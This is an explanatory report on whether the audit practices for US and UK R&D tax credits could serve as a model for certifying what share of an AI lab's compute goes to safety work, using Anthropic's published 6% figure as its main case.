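# Audits of R&amp;D expense claims as a model for certifying an AI lab's safety share of compute

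## What is a lab's safety share, and why compare it with an R&D claim?

A lab's safety share is the fraction of its computing power (compute) that goes to safety work, out of a stated total and over a stated period. On 17 September 2026, the AI lab Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July. There is no established audit that could confirm or correct this figure.

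Tax authorities and accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that claims a tax reduction for research, or reports research spending in its annual accounts, has to sort its own activity into a favoured category and an ordinary one, and an outsider then has to judge whether it sorted correctly. Their experience is the obvious place to look for a way of certifying a safety share, though the comparison is far from perfect.

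### The figure Anthropic published

The 6% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that proposes measuring how much of AI R&D AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a lab allocates its compute. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, and Anthropic offered the measures partly as tools for that. It included compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That seems right about the amount of compute but much less obviously right about its purpose, and a safety share depends on both.

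Anthropic estimated the share from a single week of use and defined safety work narrowly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report, the company left out work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. It also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort. It considers the measures prototypes and accepts that comparing labs would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such metrics.

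Two news outlets disagree about what a second number from the same week, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven research, the part of the R&D that AI carries out, went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all the company's AI R&D compute. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research devotes about twice as large a share of its compute to safety as the company's research does overall. If EconoTimes is right, the number doesn't measure safety work. An auditor would have to settle what the 12% is a percentage of before checking any records.

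### What the compute is for

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly GPUs, and their use is usually counted in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute for research, training and inference (running finished models) was around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so even a few percent of a leading lab's compute is a large amount.

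In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of how a lab might divide its chips among three uses. The first is serving customers, who pay for the lab's models to answer questions and do coding tasks. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The third is safety research, which makes the models less likely to cause harm. A capability experiment might compare two ways of training a model to write software, while a safety experiment might put a model through thousands of staged situations to find out when it deceives its user. In both kinds of research, people come up with the ideas, write the code, and use compute to run the tests. Tadepalli (2026) describes research in general this way in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

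All three uses draw on the same chips. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in a company filing that Gan quotes. So an auditor could not measure the safety share by counting chips in a data centre. A safety job differs from a capability job in the purpose of the person or agent who started it, and in whatever the lab wrote down about that purpose.

Research depends on labour as well as compute. Tadepalli uses a model, borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Doubling the compute while the staff stays the same then raises progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37%. If safety research behaves at all similarly, which is a guess, a lab could expand its safety effort substantially by hiring people while its safety share hardly changed. This gives some support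 to Anthropic's caution about its own figure. It also means that even a flawless certificate would cover only one input to safety work and would not measure the results.

### Three ways a share can be wrong

A safety share is a ratio:

safety share = compute used for safety work ÷ total compute in the stated scope

An error can enter through the definition of safety work, through the measurement of the compute, or through the choice of the total.

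The definition is the hardest of these to police, because some work is dual-purpose, serving both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful to paying customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly which activities improve capabilities. They would rather call harmless work "capabilities" by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's decision to leave dual-purpose work out of its 6% errs in the same direction. No rule stops another lab from counting such work as safety and publishing a far larger share.

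Measuring a lab's safety share is harder than it looks because chips differ in speed. Suppose a safety team runs 1,000 hours on an old chip while a capability team runs 1,000 hours on a new one that is three times as fast. The safety share is 50% by raw hours, but it falls to 25% when measured in old-chip hours, because the capability work then counts as 3,000 hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore want labs to convert all compute into one unit, such as the equivalent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and to publish the conversion ratios. A lab can also miss jobs that run on machines outside its logging system.

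The choice of total can distort the safety share as much as the other two choices, even when every job is labelled correctly. In Gan's reference case, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The table applies different choices to this lab. Its last row adds an invented assumption that 5 of the 50 percentage points of capability research are dual-purpose.

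| What the lab counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only (5 points) | All compute (100 points) | 5% |
| Safety research only (5 points) | Research compute (55 points) | 9% |
| Safety research and dual-purpose work (10 points) | Research compute (55 points) | 18% |

The lab's behaviour is the same in every row. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, as in the second row, so its share of all compute must be lower. How much lower depends on how much compute goes to serving customers. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for something other than serving paying customers. At a lab where exactly 73% went to research, 6% of research compute would be about 4.4% of all compute.

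Older targets are also hard to compare with the 6%. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, a fixed stock, on superintelligence alignment over four years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of the money budgeted for AI R&D, which is a share of money rather than compute and covers more than safety.

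The total depends on the period measured as well as on what is counted. If the period is one week, a lab in the middle of a large training run that week would show a lower safety share than the same lab a month later. It is not known whether this affected Anthropic's July figure. A lab that chose its week after seeing the data could pick one that raises its share, so an auditor has reason to want the period fixed in advance.

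### Why companies classify spending as research

Governments want more research than companies would pay for on their own, and many reward it through the tax system. In the United States the main reward is the research credit, which Congress created in 1981 and which is now in section 41 of the tax code. An ordinary business expense reduces a company's taxable profit, and a credit usually comes on top of that, reducing the tax bill itself. A company therefore saves more tax on an engineer's salary if the engineer's hours count as research.

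Suppose, to simplify, that each extra dollar of qualifying cost earns ten cents of credit. A company would then be tempted to reclassify $20 million of routine engineering wages as research, since this would save it $2 million without any additional research. It could do so without lying, because much engineering work is close enough to the boundary of what counts as research that an optimistic manager and a sceptical official can disagree in good faith about whether it qualifies.

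Companies also classify R&D spending for their financial accounts, separately from tax. US accounting rules generally make companies charge R&D costs against profit in the year they arise and disclose the total, which investors read as a rough sign of how much a company is putting into future products. International rules treat research costs the same way but record development costs as an asset on the balance sheet if the project meets certain tests. A company that wants to look inventive would prefer a large R&D figure, while one that wants to look profitable would prefer to record development costs as an asset, so that they reduce profit only gradually. The tax and accounting definitions of R&D also differ, so a company can properly report two different R&D totals for the same year.

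Neither set of rules has a category for safety research. An AI lab's accountants already have to separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, so existing audits cover part of the boundary around research compute, the denominator of Anthropic's 6%. But the split between safety and capability research affects neither the tax bill nor reported profit, so accountants have had no reason to test it.

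### The financial auditor and the tax examiner

In an audit, someone who did not prepare a claim gathers evidence, compares the claim with agreed rules, and reports a conclusion to the people who have to rely on it. Two kinds of auditor examine R&D figures, and their jobs are quite different.

A financial auditor is an accounting firm that the company hires and pays. The firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the company's position fairly, apart from errors too small to sway a reasonable investor. Accountants call this threshold "materiality". How closely the firm checks the R&D line depends on that line's size and risk. If it finds a serious misclassification, it asks the company to correct the accounts. If the company refuses, the firm can publish a qualified or adverse opinion, but it cannot fine anyone.

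A tax examiner works for the government, in the United States for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and can examine a company's research credit alone. The company has to show from its records that it qualifies for the credit. If the examiner is not convinced, they can disallow costs, and the company then owes the unpaid tax with interest and sometimes a penalty. The company can appeal within the agency or go to court. Examiners look mostly for overstated claims, because the government loses money on them.

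This difference in focus matters a good deal for a safety share. If a lab reports 6% of research compute for safety and 94% for capability, but 3 of the 6 points really belong to capability research, the capability figure is off by only about 3% while the safety figure is double what it should be. An auditor who set a tolerance for the allocation as a whole could approve it despite that error. The tax examiner's practice of testing the one favourable line on its own suits a small share much better, even though the lab would probably hire the auditor itself, as a company seeking an audit opinion does.

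### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

A company claiming R&D expenses and a lab reporting its safety share both state how much of their activity falls into a favourable category, and outsiders cannot see that activity. An engineer knows whether a month's work was research or routine maintenance, and the person who launched a training job knows what it was for, but everyone else depends on records that the company or lab made and keeps.

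Access alone does not remove that dependence for the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an outside evaluator with unusually good access to the company, though it covered a different subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust. Tax returns are confidential too, but the examiner can demand the records and a court can review the result.

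A safety share differs from an R&D claim most in its consequences. A research credit moves money from the treasury to the company, so the treasury has a motive to look for overstated claims, and both sides can calculate what an overstatement is worth. A safety share has so far affected only a lab's reputation. That weakens the incentive to cheat, which may be part of why Anthropic published a figure that leaves out work it might have counted, something a company claiming a credit has little reason to do. The lack of money at stake weakens the incentive to check at least as much, because no agency loses revenue if a lab reports 6% when it should have reported 3%.

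This could change quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposals Gan analyses, wants minimum compute shares for safety research. Under a binding minimum, every capability job that a lab labeled as safety would free chips for the race to build stronger models, making the label nearly as valuable as cash. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if the labs coordinate on pace. Dean and Larsen propose regular, independently audited compute reports, a scheme this report calls verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). They want labs to publish through a channel with penalties for misreporting, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or direct regulation, where a false figure would bring real liability.

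## How do tax rules decide which work and which costs count as research?

Section 41 of the US tax code defines qualified research separately from qualified research expenses, and British law makes much the same division. A claim can therefore fail because the work is not research or because the law excludes its costs. A safety share similarly depends on a definition of safety work and a measurement of the compute used for it.

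### The four-part test

The American test has four parts, which the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) summarise for claimants. A company has to apply all four separately to each business component, meaning a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells, leases or licenses, or uses in its own business. So it has to name what the research was for, and can't just claim that its engineering department does research. A process for manufacturing a product is a separate component from the product itself.

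First, the law must treat the cost as a domestic research or experimental expenditure, which broadly means a cost of development in the experimental or laboratory sense. Since 2025, section 174A of the tax code has let companies deduct such costs in the year they arise.

The company must also be looking for information that is technological in nature, which means that the search relies on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. The detailed federal regulation, published in the eCFR as *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, makes this requirement fairly easy to meet. The company may use existing technology, and it need not succeed or go beyond what skilled professionals already know. However, the information available to it at the outset must leave uncertain whether it can develop the component, how to do so, or what the right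 design is.

The third part requires the company to intend to use the information in a new or improved business component. Commercial projects rarely fail this part if the company can identify the component it had in mind.

The last part is the most demanding, and disputes over the credit are often about it. Substantially all of the research activities must belong to a process of experimentation, in which the company identifies an uncertainty and one or more ways of resolving it, then evaluates them, for instance by simulation or systematic trial and error. The experimentation must aim to improve function, performance, reliability or quality. Surveying customers to choose between shades of green paint doesn't qualify, because the choice is a matter of taste.

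Two software examples in the regulation show that whether work counts as research depends heavily on the method used. In both, a company needs software to spread incoming requests across several web servers. One company decides, without testing anything, to send requests to each server in turn. The other finds that existing algorithms can't handle its volatile traffic, so it designs several new ones and tests them systematically. Only the second company has done qualified research. Both may end up with software that works well, so an examiner could not tell from the finished product alone which company had done the research.

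### The 80% rule and shrinking back

"Substantially all" means at least 80%, which the company may measure by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently. In the regulation's example, a carmaker lowers the hood of a car to save fuel and has to redesign the air intake and cooling system around it. Experimentation makes up 85% of its activities, and the rest is more routine work. The whole project qualifies if the routine 15% also meets the first part of the test and falls under none of the exclusions.

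A similar rule applies to people. Under the regulation on costs, which the IRS's *Qualified research expenses* reproduces, a company normally counts an employee's wages in proportion to the time spent on qualifying work. If that work accounts for at least 80% of the wages, the company counts all of them. Both rules can apply to the same work. If an engineer spends 80% of the year on a component, and 80% of the activity on that component is experimentation, the company can count the engineer's entire salary, though only 64% of the time may have gone to experimenting. The regulation does bar the company from using the rounded-up wages to help a component reach its own 80%.

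These roundings prevent many disputes over small amounts of routine work, and a tax authority can accept them because Congress chose to be generous. They would work badly for a safety share. If a lab counted a whole project as safety work whenever at least 80% of it was, a published share of 6% could include as little as 4.8 percentage points of actual safety work. A project that was 70% safety work would count for nothing, so the result would depend heavily on how the lab divided its work into projects.

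When a component as a whole fails the test, the company may apply the test to the most significant part of it, then to smaller parts, until one passes or nothing smaller remains. Tax lawyers call this shrinking back. For example, if a motorcycle engine fails the test, the new carburetor inside it may still qualify. In another of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer installs a purchased business-management system, mostly by choosing among standard settings. The installation fails the test, but the manufacturer also tests several newly designed algorithms to find out how to keep data synchronised between the new system and an old one, and that work passes on its own.

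The shrink-back rule works only in the claimant's favour. If the engine qualifies as a whole, an examiner can't use the rule to exclude the parts that involved no experimentation. An auditor of a safety share would want to apply the rule in both directions, to count a safety experiment inside a large capability project and to exclude a large training run from a project that the lab had labelled as safety.

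### Work that never qualifies

Some work stays outside the credit however experimental it is. Section 41, which PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2026) reprints in its current form, excludes:

- research after commercial production of the component has begun
- adapting an existing component to one customer's needs
- copying an existing component
- efficiency surveys, management studies, market research, routine data collection and ordinary quality-control testing
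- most software for the company's own internal use
- research outside the United States and its territories
- research in the social sciences, arts or humanities
- research that someone else funds

Copying and routine testing are on this list because they aren't really research. Work done abroad or funded by someone else may be excellent research, but Congress did not want to pay for it. A company's qualified research expenses therefore cover much less than all its research, so they are the wrong total to use in a safety share.

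The rule excluding work done after commercial production begins is probably the hardest to apply to software. Under the regulation, production begins once a component is ready for sale or use, or meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements, and debugging after that point doesn't count as research. This works reasonably well for a tyre, but a software firm that releases a new version every week has to decide each time whether it is fixing the old product or developing an improved one.

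### The British standard

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a guide to measuring R&D called the Frascati Manual since 1963, and many governments have drawn on it for their tax definitions. Under the 2015 edition, R&D must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Uncertainty is the criterion that the American and British tests most plainly share with the manual and with each other.

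The American and British tests differ in whose uncertainty matters. HMRC's *CIRD81910* (2023), a page of the British tax authority's internal manual, reproduces government guidelines under which R&D takes place when a project seeks an advance in science or technology by resolving scientific or technological uncertainty. The advance must be in the overall knowledge or capability of the field, not just of the company. Uncertainty exists only if a competent professional working in the field could not readily deduce the answer. A firm whose engineers work out by trial and error a design that specialists elsewhere already understand could meet the American standard but would fail the British one.

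Work that repeats another company's advance still counts as R&D if that company has kept the details secret. AI labs publish only some of their methods, so several labs could each be doing R&D on the same unpublished technique.

Under the guidelines, routine computing can also count as R&D if it helps to resolve a scientific uncertainty. For example, searching for the molecular structures of possible new drugs is R&D even if the search consists of running an ordinary program on a set of data. The content of a computing job therefore doesn't determine whether it counts as R&D, just as the content of a job on an AI lab's chips doesn't determine whether it counts as safety work.

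A competent professional is someone with suitable qualifications or experience in the project's field. According to HMRC's online questionnaire for claimants, *Check if your project work qualifies as research and development*, this is usually someone directly involved in the project. In practice it tends to be the claimant's own employee. HMRC's computer specialists advise its caseworkers on software claims but, according to HMRC's *CIRD81960*, do not claim to be competent professionals in a particular company's project. The caseworker makes the decision, and if HMRC and the company disagree, HMRC may ask the company's expert to explain the uncertainty by reference to public information.

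This approach is sensible because the person who understands the work best also has an interest in the result. An outsider can't easily judge whether a problem was hard, but can check whether published papers described a solution at the time. An auditor of a safety share would face the same problem but couldn't rely on the same check, because published papers may show whether a problem was open but won't show why a lab worked on it.

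### Computers that a company rents

The US research credit's rule on computer costs is the closest precedent for measuring research compute, but it covers only rented machines. Besides wages, supplies and (usually) 65% of what it pays outside researchers, a company may count money that it pays someone else "for the right to use computers in the conduct of qualified research". The chips in a lab's own data centre aren't rented, and they don't count as supplies either, because supplies exclude anything that a company depreciates.

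The clause dates from the mainframe era. According to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, the original 1981 credit covered payments for the use of personal property in general. In 1986 Congress narrowed this to computers, which were then so expensive that small firms could not afford their own. The Treasury added three conditions in 1989: someone other than the claimant must own and operate the computer, it must be off the claimant's premises, and the claimant must not be its primary user. Neither the clause nor the conditions have changed since.

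The credit rules fit cloud computing poorly. The article, from the accounting firm KPMG, points out that they define neither "computer" nor "primary user". In a cloud service, the computer could be the physical server or all the hardware and software that handles a request. Even if "primary" means more than half of the use, a customer on shared servers has no obvious way to find out what fraction of each one it used. KPMG advises companies that claim the credit, so it has an interest in looser rules, but the terms are in fact undefined. An AI lab that rented an entire cluster of chips for its sole use would seem to be the primary user, and for that reason could be unable to claim any of the cost, even if it used the cluster only for research.

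Under section 41, as published on the US government's govinfo site, a claimant must also subtract any rent it receives for substantially identical computers. This prevents a company from renting machines, subletting them, and claiming the full cost.

Britain took up the question much later. HMRC used to treat hosting, the rental of remote servers, as closer to a digital rental cost than to software, so hosting didn't qualify. The British magazine Tax Adviser, which is separate from the similarly named American one, reported that many suppliers' invoices did not separate hosting from the software sold with it, and that some companies left out significant R&D costs because splitting the bill was too much trouble. Parliament then made cloud computing costs eligible for accounting periods starting on or after 1 April 2023. The amendment, *R&D expenditure on data and cloud computing*, covers remote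 storage, hardware, operating systems and software platforms. It excludes services that give the company a right to sell the data, and largely excludes those that give it a right to share the data with others.

British law's main restriction is that the cloud service must be used directly in R&D, whoever its primary user is. Staff who recruit researchers may count as an indirect part of an R&D project, but the cloud-based personnel software they use does not qualify. HMRC's *CIRD135000* applies the same restriction under the reliefs now in force. Building one's own cloud infrastructure doesn't qualify under this heading either, so the British rules, like the American ones, favour rented machines.

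### Splitting one bill

Most companies use the same cloud account for development and for running their live products. When a service is used only partly for R&D, British law allows a claim for the "appropriate proportion" of its cost, under *Software, data licences, cloud computing services or consumable items*, a part of the Corporation Tax Act 2009. Draft guidance in HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) tax reliefs* (2023) gives three examples of a reasonable basis for the split: staff hours, numbers of licences, and the ratio of data stored for R&D to data stored for other purposes. The American regulation on rented computers gives no formula, so a claimant has to work out a method and defend it.

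Under HMRC's software guidance, whether testing counts as R&D depends on its purpose. It counts if the results feed back into work on an unresolved technical problem, but not if the problem is solved and the tests only confirm that the software works. Releasing the software to the live system and routine maintenance afterwards don't count either. Two identical test runs a month apart can therefore be classified differently.

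Suppose a software firm has three projects and a cloud bill of $1 million for the year. Assume its other spending is split among the projects in the same proportions as the cloud cost. The firm rents a small part of the capacity of shared servers, so it meets the three American conditions.

The firm spends $300,000 of the bill on new software for balancing customers' requests across servers. Of this, $255,000 is for testing candidate algorithms and $45,000 is for developing the ordinary code around them. The firm spends another $200,000 building an online shop from a purchased package, including $40,000 for trying out new ways to synchronize the shop's data with an older system. The remaining $500,000 keeps the firm's existing product running for customers. No competent professional could readily have deduced how to balance the requests or synchronize the data.

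| Project | Cloud cost | Counts in the US | Counts in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing software | $300,000 | $300,000 | $255,000 |
| Online shop | $200,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Live product | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $340,000 | $295,000 |

The balancing software passes the American 80% rule because 85% of the activity is experimentation, so its ordinary code counts as research too. The British rules don't round up in this way, so they exclude the $45,000 that did nothing to resolve the uncertainty. The online shop as a whole fails in the United States because only 20% of the activity is experimentation, but the synchronisation work qualifies on its own under the shrink-back rule. In Britain that work counts as a small R&D project inside a larger commercial one. The live product fails in both countries, in the United States because the work comes after commercial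 production and in Britain because it is the ordinary supply of a service.

If the firm had rented dedicated servers, its American total might fall from $340,000 to nothing, although it had done exactly the same research.

The table also assumes that the firm knows which project used which servers. Suppose it doesn't know, and splits the bill by staff hours, one of the methods HMRC's guidance suggests. Engineers spend half their time on the balancing software, a fifth on the shop and the rest on the live product. The balancing software is then assigned $500,000 of the bill, of which 85% counts, and the British claim rises by 58%, from $295,000 to $465,000. An officer might well reject this split as unreasonable if better usage data existed, but would first have to know that the data existed.

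Staff hours would be an especially bad basis for a safety share. If safety research uses less compute per researcher than capability research, as Anthropic's caution about its own figure suggests, splitting compute by staff hours would consistently overstate the safety share. HMRC suggests keeping a record of each access to the service, how long it lasted and the reason for it, which would be much more useful. A cloud provider's meter can supply the times, but the reason has to come from the company.

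### Work that serves two purposes

Tax law mostly avoids the dual-purpose problem because work can be both research and commercial. The American test requires an intended use in the company's business, and a British R&D project can be part of a commercial one. An examiner can therefore decide whether the company was experimenting without deciding who would benefit. A safety share, however, treats safety and capability as competing categories, and the research test can't separate them. An experiment that makes a model less likely to deceive its users improves reliability, and one that makes it better at programming improves performance. Both rely on computer science and compare alternatives, so both would pass all four parts of the American test.

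The tax rules do address competing purposes in one area, software that serves both a company's own administration and its dealings with outsiders such as customers. Software for internal administration must pass an extra test, which requires it to be innovative, carry significant economic risk, and have no adequate equivalent on the market. Connecting an old accounting system to a new one can fail this test even when it involves real experimentation, if the company was confident of finding a design in reasonable time. Software for customers is exempt from the extra test, so companies have reason to describe their software that way.

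The regulation deals with the mixture in stages:

1. It presumes that software with both functions is internal.
2. If the company can identify a part that serves only outsiders, that part escapes the extra test.
3. For an inseparable remainder, the company may count 25% of the qualifying costs, provided it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use. It may measure the use by processing time, among other methods.

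In one of the regulation's examples, a company spends $50,000 on such software. Half of the money goes to a part that only outsiders use, and that $25,000 counts in full. Outsiders account for 15% of the other half's processing time, so a quarter of its cost, $6,250, also counts. If they had accounted for 5%, none of the second half would have counted unless it passed the innovation test.

The flat 25% is crude because it is the same whether outsiders account for 15% of the use or 60%, but it spares both sides an argument about the exact proportion. The presumption against the claimant also rewards companies that separate their work cleanly. For the lab in Gan's reference case, a 25% allowance for dual-purpose work would give a safety share of about 11% of research compute, compared with 9% if none of that work counted and 18% if all of it did. There is no particular reason to think 25% is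 the right figure, but two labs that used it would at least treat dual-purpose work the same way.

British rules are stricter in the comparable case of a company creating software as a tool for an R&D project. That work counts automatically only if the tool is solely for use in R&D. A safety share defined this way would exclude every tool that capability researchers also used, which might be most of an AI lab's tools.

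The American rule also classifies software by the company's intent and the circumstances when development began. If a company writes software for its own offices and later improves it for sale, the improvements count as separate software and the original remains internal. On the same principle, a tool that a lab built to detect deception would remain safety work even if it later proved useful for training stronger models, while adapting it for training would be capability research. This would protect the lab from being judged in hindsight, but it would also make the classification depend on evidence of what the lab intended at the start.

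## What records must a claimant keep, and when must they be made?

American law mostly lets companies choose which records to keep. Section 6001 of the tax code requires every taxpayer to keep records that establish what it claims. For the research credit, the IRS adds only that the records must be "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to show that the costs qualify. Timesheets, test reports, emails and accounting entries can all serve, and no rule sets a deadline for creating them. A company with weak records can still lose the credit. According to *Substantiation and recordkeeping*, a chapter of the IRS's audit guide, examiners need not accept an estimate of research costs if documents exist that would verify the actual amount.

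The date of a record matters most when the dispute is about intent. A note written at the start of a project is better evidence of what the company wanted to find out than one written for the tax return, because nobody yet knew how the work would end or how much credit it might earn. The later note may reflect only what someone remembered, or what they hoped an examiner would believe.

### A rule withdrawn before it took effect

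In 1998 the IRS proposed that companies record the results of their experiments, and companies objected that genuine experimentation in industry does not always involve recording results. The IRS's *Final Research Credit Regs* (2001) replaced this proposal with a lighter requirement to describe each project in writing before it began or in its early stages. The description had to cover the principal questions and the information the company was looking for, and that information had to go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals. If a company also wrote down why it believed the information met that standard, and cooperated with the examiner, the IRS would presume that it was right unless the agency could show otherwise.

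The IRS estimated that 12,000 companies would spend an average of 1.5 hours a year on these records, or 18,000 hours in total. That looks far too low for a company with many projects. Even at 2.5 hours, the top of the agency's range, a company that started 200 projects in a year would have only 45 seconds per project.

The regulations came out on 3 January 2001. Later that month, the IRS (2001) reopened them in response to complaints and asked specifically for comments on the documentation requirement. The requirement was due to cover projects starting from 5 March, but the IRS postponed it and in December proposed to drop it, so it never took effect.

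The Treasury and the IRS gave three reasons in their December proposal. Congress had warned in 1999 that the credit should not depend on "unreasonable recordkeeping requirements". Research also varied so much between companies that they thought claimants needed flexibility in how they proved their claims. And they accepted that tracking research costs can force a company to create records it has no other business use for. Another reason was probably that the same proposal abolished the common-knowledge standard, so much of what companies would have had to write down no longer mattered.

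The Tax Executives Institute, an association of corporate tax staff, had considered the duty onerous and hoped the new rules would reduce disputes. The final regulations, published in the Federal Register (2004), added no record-keeping duty beyond section 6001, and this is still the case.

### Interviews after the fact

The disputes continued. GAO, the federal government's audit office, reported to Congress in 2009 what it had heard from tax advisers and IRS officials. The advisers complained that examiners regularly demanded contemporaneous records even though the IRS had dropped the requirement in 2001. Examiners preferred project accounting, in which a company records costs against individual projects, and had become much less willing to accept accounts kept by cost centre, such as a department, or a hybrid of the two.

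The IRS officials disagreed, saying that more companies had project accounts than the advisers suggested and that consultants ignored these accounts because the accounts limited what a company could claim. Instead, consultants surveyed or interviewed managers and technical experts about how much of their staff's time had gone to research, and sometimes used one year's answers to support claims for several earlier years. GAO pointed out that the experts would have an incentive to overstate the research and that the IRS would have no way to verify what they said.

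Strict record-keeping requirements also burden companies. One consulting firm told GAO that it had moved all its clients to project accounting, which worked but was extremely difficult for the businesses. Other advisers said that many companies would not take on that effort just to claim the credit. GAO called this a difficult trade-off between deterring honest claimants and accepting overstated claims. A 2010 article in The Tax Adviser criticized the IRS as unfair for applying a higher standard than its published rules contained. Despite its faults, the 2001 duty had at least told companies in advance what to write down.

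Advisers also sold ready-made claims, which were common enough that the IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide* (2008) included a section on the typical prepackaged study. IRS officials told GAO that in many cases the claimant settled for 50 cents on the dollar as soon as the agency challenged the claim. A company that can expect to keep half of a weak claim has an incentive to file one. Companies that go to court instead of settling can lose because they lack records.

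### Section G of Form 6765

The IRS has since tried to get more information when companies file. Since 2021 it has expected companies that claim a research credit on an amended return to say which business components the claim covers and what research they did on each. In September 2023 it proposed extending much of this to ordinary returns through Section G, a new part of Form 6765, which companies use to claim the credit.

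In Section G a company lists its business components in descending order of cost. It stops when the list covers 80% of its qualified research expenses or reaches 50 components, and reports everything else as one aggregate entry. For each component on the list it gives:

- a name or code consistent with the books and records that support the claim
- the type of component and, for software, whether it is for internal use
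- wages, split into doing research, directly supervising it and directly supporting it
- the costs of supplies, rented computers and outside researchers

The IRS instructions exempt qualified small businesses that take the credit against payroll tax. They also exempt a company that claims the credit on its original return, has no more than $1.5 million of qualified research expenses, and averaged no more than $50 million in gross receipts over the previous three years.

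Section G reveals less when a company's costs are spread over many components. Suppose two companies each claim $100 million. The first has ten components of equal cost, so it lists eight of them, which cover $80 million. The second has 2,000 components of equal cost, so the 50 it lists cover $2.5 million, and the other $97.5 million goes into the aggregate entry.

If an auditor applied the same threshold to a safety share, the list of largest projects would have to cover 80% of the compute that the lab had labelled as safety, just as Section G covers only costs that a company has claimed as research. In Gan's reference case, capability research takes about 91% of a lab's research compute, so a list covering 80% of the total might not include a single safety project.

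Because the names must match the company's books, an examiner can trace a figure from the return to a project. That should expose a claimant who has a total but doesn't know which products it belongs to. Section G is much weaker evidence of intent. The 2023 draft would have required a description of the information that each component's research sought to discover, much like the note the IRS dropped in 2001. After comments, the IRS removed this requirement for original returns in June 2024. No rule stops a company from working out all of its Section G figures after the year ends.

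Corporate tax departments objected to the remaining requirements. The Tax Executives Institute's *TEI Comments on Proposed Form 6765 Instructions* (2025) called the official time estimate unrealistic. That estimate allowed about 18 hours to keep records for the form, learn the rules and file it. The institute also doubted that the information would help the IRS choose which claims to audit, because a project's name can make the work sound more or less inventive than it is.

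The institute's members have an obvious interest in reporting less, but one of its arguments is hard to rebut. It predicted that when software could be classed as either internal or not, no company would choose the label that counts against it. A lab that had to meet a binding minimum safety share would be similarly tempted to label dual-purpose work as safety.

Advisers also found practical problems. Plante Moran, an accounting firm, notes that one supply purchase or contract can serve several components, and that even a detailed expense system may not show how to divide it. Component names can also reveal commercial secrets. *IRS R&D Credit Form Needs Better Fit With Taxpayer Expectations* (2026), a Bloomberg Tax article by two advisers at the accounting firm Baker Tilly, reports that more than 100 practitioners had discussed the revised form and read several items differently, with too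 little guidance to determine who was right. Two companies with identical research could therefore report it differently, even though the IRS introduced the form partly for consistency.

The IRS first made Section G optional for 2024 and planned to require it from 2025, then postponed the requirement to tax years beginning after 2025 (IRS, 2025). Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Mulling Tweak to Panned R&D Tax Credit Form Requirement* (2026) reported in March that David Hudson, a senior IRS adviser, had said the requirement was "still being evaluated" and could change to reduce the burden. Hudson also wondered whether companies that did not already record this information would just "cobble the information together" in a way that did not help the IRS.

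No further delay has followed. KPMG's *Final updated instructions for Form 6765* (2026) confirmed the start date in February. In November, Hehle's *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study* (2026) still described Section G as mandatory for 2026 returns. Hehle thinks the spreadsheets and interviews that most accounting firms rely on are unsuited to Section G. Companies will first have to file it in 2027, so it is too early to know whether it will change how they keep records or only how much they reconstruct afterwards.

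### The British form

Britain still requires the written explanation that the IRS removed. Since 8 August 2023, a company claiming R&D relief has had to send HMRC an additional information form for each accounting period. For the projects it covers, the company must describe the state of knowledge at the start, the advance it sought, the uncertainties it faced and how it tried to overcome them. A company with up to three projects must describe them all. One with more can generally stop once its descriptions cover half of its qualifying spending, as long as it describes at least three.

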